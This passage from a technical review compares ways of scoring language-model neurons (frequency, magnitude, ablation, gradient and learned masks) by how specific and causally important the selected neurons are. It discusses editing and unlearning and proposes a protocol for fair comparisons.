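*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their selected neurons on average, and two from different domains shared 3.0%. Even 3.0% is far above the 0.1% or less that random sets would share, so the selected sets probably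 include some general-purpose neurons.

They then removed one task's neurons and measured accuracy on the other tasks.

| Domain of the removed neurons | Accuracy drop, other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop, tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All | 25.9% | 2.5% |

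Han and colleagues also checked whether tasks in a domain shared neurons only because the tasks used the same words, which was the concern behind the earlier comparisons with untrained models. They tested GPT-2, which can represent the words but can't do the reasoning tasks. It separated language from reasoning but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

Neither study included frequency or magnitude, so neither shows that activation scores would be less specific. Han and colleagues mention earlier work by AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), who selected neurons by contrasting activations. Those neurons had a causal role in language tasks, but the results for reasoning were mixed. Activation contrasts might therefore work better for language than for reasoning. Researchers could test this by running both scores on Han and colleagues' tasks.

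### Consistency across examples

The low reuse in Li and Subramani's results means that a task's neurons explain little of what happens on any one example. In a model with 229,376 neurons, the top 10% for an example is about 22,900 neurons. At the median reuse of 3.9%, only about 900 of them belong to the task's set. Each neuron in the set is in the top 10% for at least half of the examples, so the set has between 900 and 1,800 neurons. Raising the requirement from half of the examples to 85% left almost no neurons.

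Low reuse doesn't necessarily mean the score is flawed, because different additions may use different neurons for different digits, and science questions draw on different facts. An always-on neuron like A could appear on every list for every task, so consistency is informative only for sets that have also passed the specificity test. Frequency has a built-in advantage on consistency, because a neuron must fire on many examples to get a high frequency score.

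Li and Subramani's own procedure uses a form of frequency, since it counts how often a neuron is among the most important 10%. Their results show that counting can produce specific sets of neurons if researchers count the right events.

Counting how often a neuron ranks among the top attributions can still miss rare neurons. Suppose we score the five neurons on each task prompt with gradient times activation and list the top two. A is on all ten lists, B on seven or eight, and C on only two. If we keep only neurons that appear on at least half of the lists, we keep A and B but drop C, although C has the largest average effect. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the average attribution alongside the count.

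The choice of gradient method also changes which neurons are selected. For the same task, the neurons selected with integrated gradients and with RelP had a Jaccard index (the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one set) of 0.16. Two sets of equal size with that index share about 28% of their neurons. For components, the index was 0.23. The components selected with integrated gradients for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so switching methods changed the selected components more than switching tasks did.

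Both neuron sets passed the tests of necessity and specificity on most tasks, so there may be several good sets, as one would expect in a model with many partly redundant neurons. Disagreement between a frequency score and a gradient score therefore doesn't show that frequency is wrong, since two gradient scores also disagree almost completely. Only an intervention can show which set has more effect.

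### Finding a neuron and editing it

Researchers sometimes judge a score by whether they can edit the model at the neurons it selects. Hase and colleagues challenged this test in 2023, arguing, in Chang and colleagues' summary, that success at editing is uncorrelated with success at locating. Boglioni and colleagues cite the same work, along with a later study, as evidence that targeting the parameters a localization method picks out does not explain why edits and unlearning succeed.

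In the worked example, suppose an editor wants to raise the output metric by 1 on as many task prompts as possible without changing it on other prompts. C is the most important neuron for the task, but it is inactive on eight of the ten task prompts, so changing its output weights has no effect there. B is active at 0.2 on nine task prompts and one reference prompt, so raising its coefficient from 0.5 to 5.5 adds 1 to the metric on each of them. B is therefore the best neuron for this edit, although it contributes almost nothing to the original model.

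The frequency ratio ranks B first, so frequency may be a good guide to where an edit would take effect even when it is a poor guide to what the model currently uses. This could help explain why training frequently active neurons improved translation in Tan and colleagues' work.

Location may matter more when the aim is to erase something permanently. Boglioni and colleagues found that current unlearning methods could stop a model from revealing personal details while mostly changing the wrong weights. Attacks could then recover the details. When they restricted a simple gradient-based method to the weights that held the details, it erased the details well and resisted such attacks. An erasure that survives attempts to reverse it is therefore better evidence of accurate location than a change in output, which is only weak evidence.

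### A protocol for comparing scores

The comparison should start by taking the same number of top-ranked neurons from each score, at several set sizes. The table shows the average drop in the worked example's output metric on the task prompts after removing these neurons.

| Neurons removed | Frequency ratio | Zero ablation on task | Difference in mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
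| 2 | 0.09 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 1.39 | 2.29 |

Zero ablation beats frequency at the first three sizes but loses at the fourth, because by then frequency has selected both duplicates. An experiment at a single size could therefore favor either score, depending on the size. Both scores should also select the same number of neurons from each layer, so that the comparison doesn't depend on how their scales change with depth.

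The rest of the protocol follows from the experiments above.

1. **Use the same contrast.** Every score should use the same task set, the same reference set and the same rule for comparing them. Setting a gradient contrast against raw frequency would mostly test the reference set. Each score should also appear without a contrast, to show how much the reference set adds.
2. **Tune the firing threshold.** In gated models, the researcher should try counting at the gate, counting large absolute activations, and giving each neuron its own threshold. A separate set of prompts should decide between these options. The other scores should get the same number of attempts to tune their own settings, such as ε or the number of integration steps.
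3. **Test on new prompts.** These should differ from the scoring prompts in more than a few words. For the gift task, Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public data. It also helps to measure something other than the gradient's target, such as the accuracy of complete answers.
4. **Choose an independent ablation value.** Zero favours gradient times activation, as in Shilov and colleagues' tests. Mueller and colleagues saw a similar effect with matched prompts. On the gift task in GPT-2, attribution patching had an error of 0.03 when it used the same replacement values as the evaluation, and 0.29 when it used means. If no value is neutral between the scores, the researcher should report several and check whether the order changes.
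5. **Include matched random controls.** Each control should have the same number of neurons in each layer as the chosen set, and there should be many random draws. A second control, matched for average activation, would show whether a set does damage only because its neurons are large. Removing the sets chosen for other tasks tests specificity.
6. **Cover several models and tasks.** The models should include both ReLU and gated layers. The tasks should include long answers as well as single words. With many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance, so Chang and colleagues divided their significance threshold by the number of tests.
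7. **Report the cost.** For each prompt, frequency and magnitude take one forward pass, gradient times activation the equivalent of about three, integrated gradients with ten steps about 30, and single-neuron ablation one pass per neuron.

A score would outperform frequency if removing the neurons it ranks highest harmed the task more, relative to other tasks, than removing the most frequently active ones. This should hold across most sizes and most models, and the advantage should be larger than the variation between tasks, not just between prompts. If two scores tie, the one that takes less compute is preferable, which would usually be frequency or magnitude.

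### What each kind of score has shown

No published comparison of language-model neurons meets all of these conditions. The table lists what each kind of score would need to show and how much of that the evidence supports.

| Score | What it would have to show | What researchers have shown | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | A magnitude contrast selects more damaging and more specific neurons than a frequency contrast with a tuned threshold. | Pochinkov and Schoots found magnitude the most reliable of four scores overall, but about level with frequency in OPT's feed-forward layers. Siam and colleagues found that a magnitude contrast beats random pruning. | A comparison with tuned frequency in gated models |
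| Ablation | Single-neuron effects predict the damage from removing a group, by a large enough margin to justify the extra passes. | Chang and colleagues found that it beats activation times output norm in GPT2-XL and roughly ties with it on the target text in Pythia-2.8B. | Any direct comparison with frequency on language-model neurons |
| Gradient | Its advantage persists when the test uses a different metric and ablation value, and on tasks with long answers. | Molchanov and colleagues found that it beats frequency on image channels. Shilov and colleagues found that it beats activation size on single predictions. Li and Subramani and Han and colleagues found specific neuron sets. Le and Li's related backward-tracing score did more damage than LAPE, but its sets were not specific. | A comparison with a frequency contrast on the same neurons, across several models and tasks |
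| Group | Its neurons do more damage at the same set size without extra harm to other tasks, and repeated runs select similar neurons. | Chang and colleagues found that learned masks recover the most injected neurons and erase the most memorised text, but often with more harm to other text. | A frequency baseline, repeated training runs and a comparison at equal cost |
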